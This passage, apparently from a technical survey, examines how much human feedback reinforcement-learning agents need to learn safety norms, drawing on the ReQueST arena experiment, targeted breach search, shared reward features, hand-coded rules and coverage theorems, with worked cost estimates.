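Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid danger. These 160 person-hours provided the data for the learned simulator. Labelling took another ten person-hours. For each of 700 short clips of imagined behaviour, a contractor drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The curves tended to fall below zero near the edge. Ten hours for 700 clips works out to 51 seconds each (own calculation), though the paper gives about 90. At either rate, drawing one curve takes as long as ten or more comparisons.

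The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning with the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors while they explored.

Near misses were enough to teach the agent to avoid falls. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process with new drawings, the agent was about as safe as before. The judges could mark the approach to the edge as bad, so the agent learned to keep away from it. Clips can therefore omit actual breaches, but only when the danger gives some visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup goes from safely held to broken almost instantly.

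The experiment also shows that rare events limit learning. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple, because the program had generated them from random actions. With simple good, unsafe and neutral labels, the agent barely ate one apple consistently. The drawn curves worked better because they gave information about distance in every frame, even when nothing happened.

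### Searching for breaches

Saunders and colleagues also recommend seeking out catastrophes, for example with an agent that first learns in simulation to cause them. This lowers $\rho$ in their formula. For the robot arm, a program could temporarily reward contact with the glass and save the collisions as clips. Someone has to specify the glass first, so this search can find more examples of a known norm but can't discover new norms.

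A sample chosen by searching for violations doesn't show how often the agent breaks a norm in normal operation. If a quarter of the selected clips show collisions, the normal rate could still be one in 100 or one in a million. Estimating that rate requires a separate random sample of the final agent's behaviour. To support a claim that fewer than one clip in 10,000 contains a breach, a judge would have to watch about 30,000 random clips without finding any, which takes about 17 hours at two seconds each (own calculation).

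### Separate labels or shared features

The simplest way to teach many norms is to collect labels for each. RLSF and TraCeS, the two methods for learning constraints described earlier, mostly worked this way, training a new cost function for each task on hundreds to thousands of episodes. At 1,000 episodes per norm, 20 norms would take 20,000 episodes, or about 139 hours of video at 25 seconds per episode (own calculation). Separate labels show which norm an episode breaks and let a designer change one norm without relearning the rest.

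Several norms can also share one set of labels. Chirra and colleagues used a single "unsafe" label for three driving rules, and the number of episodes was in the same range as for single rules. However, a model trained with such a label can fail to learn a rarely broken norm with little effect on the average result.

The other approach relies on shared features. If a network already represents objects, contacts and distances, each new norm should need fewer examples. The best evidence for this in continuous control comes from Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained reward models, though they were tested on new goals rather than new norms. After training on 1.5 million earlier comparisons, the models learned new tasks with a twentieth of the usual queries.

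Other similar results involve new agents rather than new norms. The cost function in RLSF worked for a second robot, and the Pong Blocker worked unchanged for agents with different learning algorithms. These results show that a designer doesn't have to collect feedback on the same norm again for each new agent. They don't show how much feedback a twentieth norm would need after the first nineteen.

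The work of building a learned simulator can also be shared, since Reddy and colleagues point out that the same simulator can serve any number of later tasks. If 20 norms each needed the ten hours of labelling that Rahtz and colleagues used, the total would be 360 hours with a shared simulator, compared with 3,400 for 20 separate projects (own calculation). This assumes that the recordings include the situations each norm covers. A simulator learned from people walking around an arena can't show what happens when the agent spills water.

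In the Saunders formula, shared features lower $N_{\text{cat}}$, the number of breaches the model needs, while search lowers $\rho$, the number of clips per breach. If shared features cut the 120 examples for the robot arm by a factor of 20, to six, the time for the trained arm would fall from 667 hours to 33 (own calculation). At a rate of one breach in 10,000 clips, finding six would still require watching 60,000 clips.

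### Writing rules down instead

Some norms need no labels because a programmer can write them as code. A torque limit, for example, takes one line that compares each joint's torque with a maximum. The program can run this check at every step of training, so it catches even rare breaches, and it works even though video can't show torque. It can also count the breaches in all stored experience exactly, whereas a sample of clips gives only a bound.

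Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coded checks do not scale to complex settings with diverse accidents. The norm "do not hurt anyone" covers crushing a finger, dropping a pan and blocking a fire exit, and no list of formulas would be complete. Designers often have to choose between an exact written rule that is too narrow and a broader learned rule that is unreliable.

Many projects can combine written and learned parts. Yifru and Baheri wrote the form of each rule and learned only its numbers. Rahtz and colleagues added a written bonus to their learned reward because the contractors' curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so without the bonus the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. The agent received 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps, which usually meant that it had eaten the apple.

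A rough written rule can also choose clips for the judge, for example by flagging every clip with a large contact force. If the rule flags 1% of all clips and catches 90% of the collisions with the glass, about one in 111 flagged clips shows a collision, compared with one in 10,000 of all clips. Collecting 120 examples then takes about 7 hours instead of 667 (own calculation). The rule misses the other 10% of collisions, so a few unflagged clips are worth including in each session.

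### The coverage condition in theory

Theoretical guarantees for preference-based learning include exposure as an explicit assumption, usually called coverage. Yang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for an idealised version of OPRIDE, their method for learning from stored data. The policy's expected shortfall from the best possible return is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}\log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d\,\log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}.$$

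In this formula, $N$ is the amount of stored data, $K$ is the number of queries and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The terms in vertical bars are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and reward differences. The constant $d$ measures how complex the possible rewards are, and $\kappa$ measures how nonlinear the link between rewards and choices is.

The coverage coefficient $C^{\dagger}$ measures how well estimates made on the stored data carry over to the situations a policy would encounter. It is at most the highest ratio of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the data contain it. If a good policy spends 1% of its time next to the glass and the data only 0.001%, the ratio is 1,000, and in the worst case the guarantee needs about 1,000 times as much data as with perfect coverage (own calculation). More answers don't reduce the first term, because $K$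 appears only in the second. Quadrupling the number of queries roughly halves the second term.

If the data never contain the situation, the coefficient can be infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, in offline learning generally, no algorithm can guarantee better results than the policy that collected the data when those data lack situations that the best policy visits.

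For labelled pairs, *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) expresses the condition as a candidate reward model's error in estimating the difference between a target policy and a baseline policy, divided by its typical error on the labelled data. If no labelled clip shows a collision, a candidate that is correct except that it ignores the glass makes no errors on the labels. If the baseline policy hits the glass and the target policy doesn't, that candidate gets the difference between them wrong, and the ratio has no upper limit.

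*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when the judge compares whole trajectories, the data have to cover trajectories and not only individual steps, which can be exponentially harder. Suppose each step offers two actions, the data were collected by choosing between them at random, and the best policy always goes left. Half of the attempts go left at any given step, but on average only one ten-step attempt in 1,024 goes left every time (own calculation). A norm about the order of events, such as closing the gripper before lifting, has the same problem.

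Even with good coverage, these theorems bound only the average return. If a policy loses 10 points for hitting the glass and hits it in one episode out of 10,000, its average return drops by 0.001 points (own calculation). A policy can therefore be within 0.001 points of the best possible return and still break the norm.

### The case for a modest budget

A small budget will probably cover more norms than the exposure arithmetic suggests. Untrained agents break many norms, so examples are easy to collect early in training. One clip can show a breach of any norm, and people who put safety first will mark down unsafe clips without being asked separate questions, as Lin and Brown assume. Near misses can be used in place of breaches, and a simulator can produce both on demand.

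Labels are also cheap. Christiano and colleagues used the minimum wage when they argued that further savings in feedback brought diminishing returns. At that wage, the 15,000 comparisons needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 breach cost about $120. The 667 hours needed for 120 examples cost about $4,800 (own calculation). A company that builds robots could pay $4,800 for each of 20 norms.

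An agent may not need to see a breach to avoid it. Many offline algorithms keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, which is why Li and colleagues' agents could learn good behaviour from wrong rewards. If people followed every norm while recording the data, an agent that stays close to their behaviour follows those norms too, including any that nobody thought to list.

Theory also offers some support for agents that explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the difficulty of online learning by the best coverage that any dataset could provide, rather than by the coverage of a fixed one. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) prove that an agent can approach the best policy with one yes-or-no answer per round about two complete trajectories. Their algorithm adds random variation to its value estimates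 so that the agent keeps trying new behaviour.

### Where the optimistic case falls short

A reward model trained on early breaches learns about the mistakes of an unskilled agent. A skilled agent can make different ones. In Road Runner, a new way of dying appeared only after 16 million frames, by which point a judge would have had to watch many harmless frames for each useful one. Agents can also forget. In Pong, an agent that was penalized for breaches but not blocked from committing them kept returning to the forbidden zone, because it forgot what it had learned about breaches as they became rare. A reward model trained on all stored labels keeps its old examples, but the policy can still return to breaches it had learned to avoid.

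The $4,800 price assumes a rate of one clip in 10,000. At one in a million, the same 120 examples would cost $480,000 (own calculation). For the most serious harms, even one in a million may be too high a rate.

Staying close to recorded behaviour works only when there are recordings of the task done safely. Someone who has them may need preference learning only to improve on them, which requires departing from the recorded behaviour.

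The theorem about one answer per round is too weak to set a budget. After $K$ rounds, it bounds the total shortfall by a quantity of order

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}},\qquad \beta=\frac{2\nu}{d}+1,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the number of values that describe a state and action and $\nu$ is the assumed smoothness of the reward and the physics. For Hopper, with 14 values and a moderate smoothness of 2.5, the exponent is 0.98. The bound on the average shortfall per round then shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about $10^{15}$ times as many answers (own calculation). Real agents may learn much faster than the bound, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

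The smoothness assumption also fits safety norms badly. It implies that similar situations have similar rewards, so an answer about one applies to others like it. A gripper holding the porcelain cup is in almost the same position as one that has just let go, so a smooth model trained on labels for thousands of secure grips would rate the open gripper nearly as highly.
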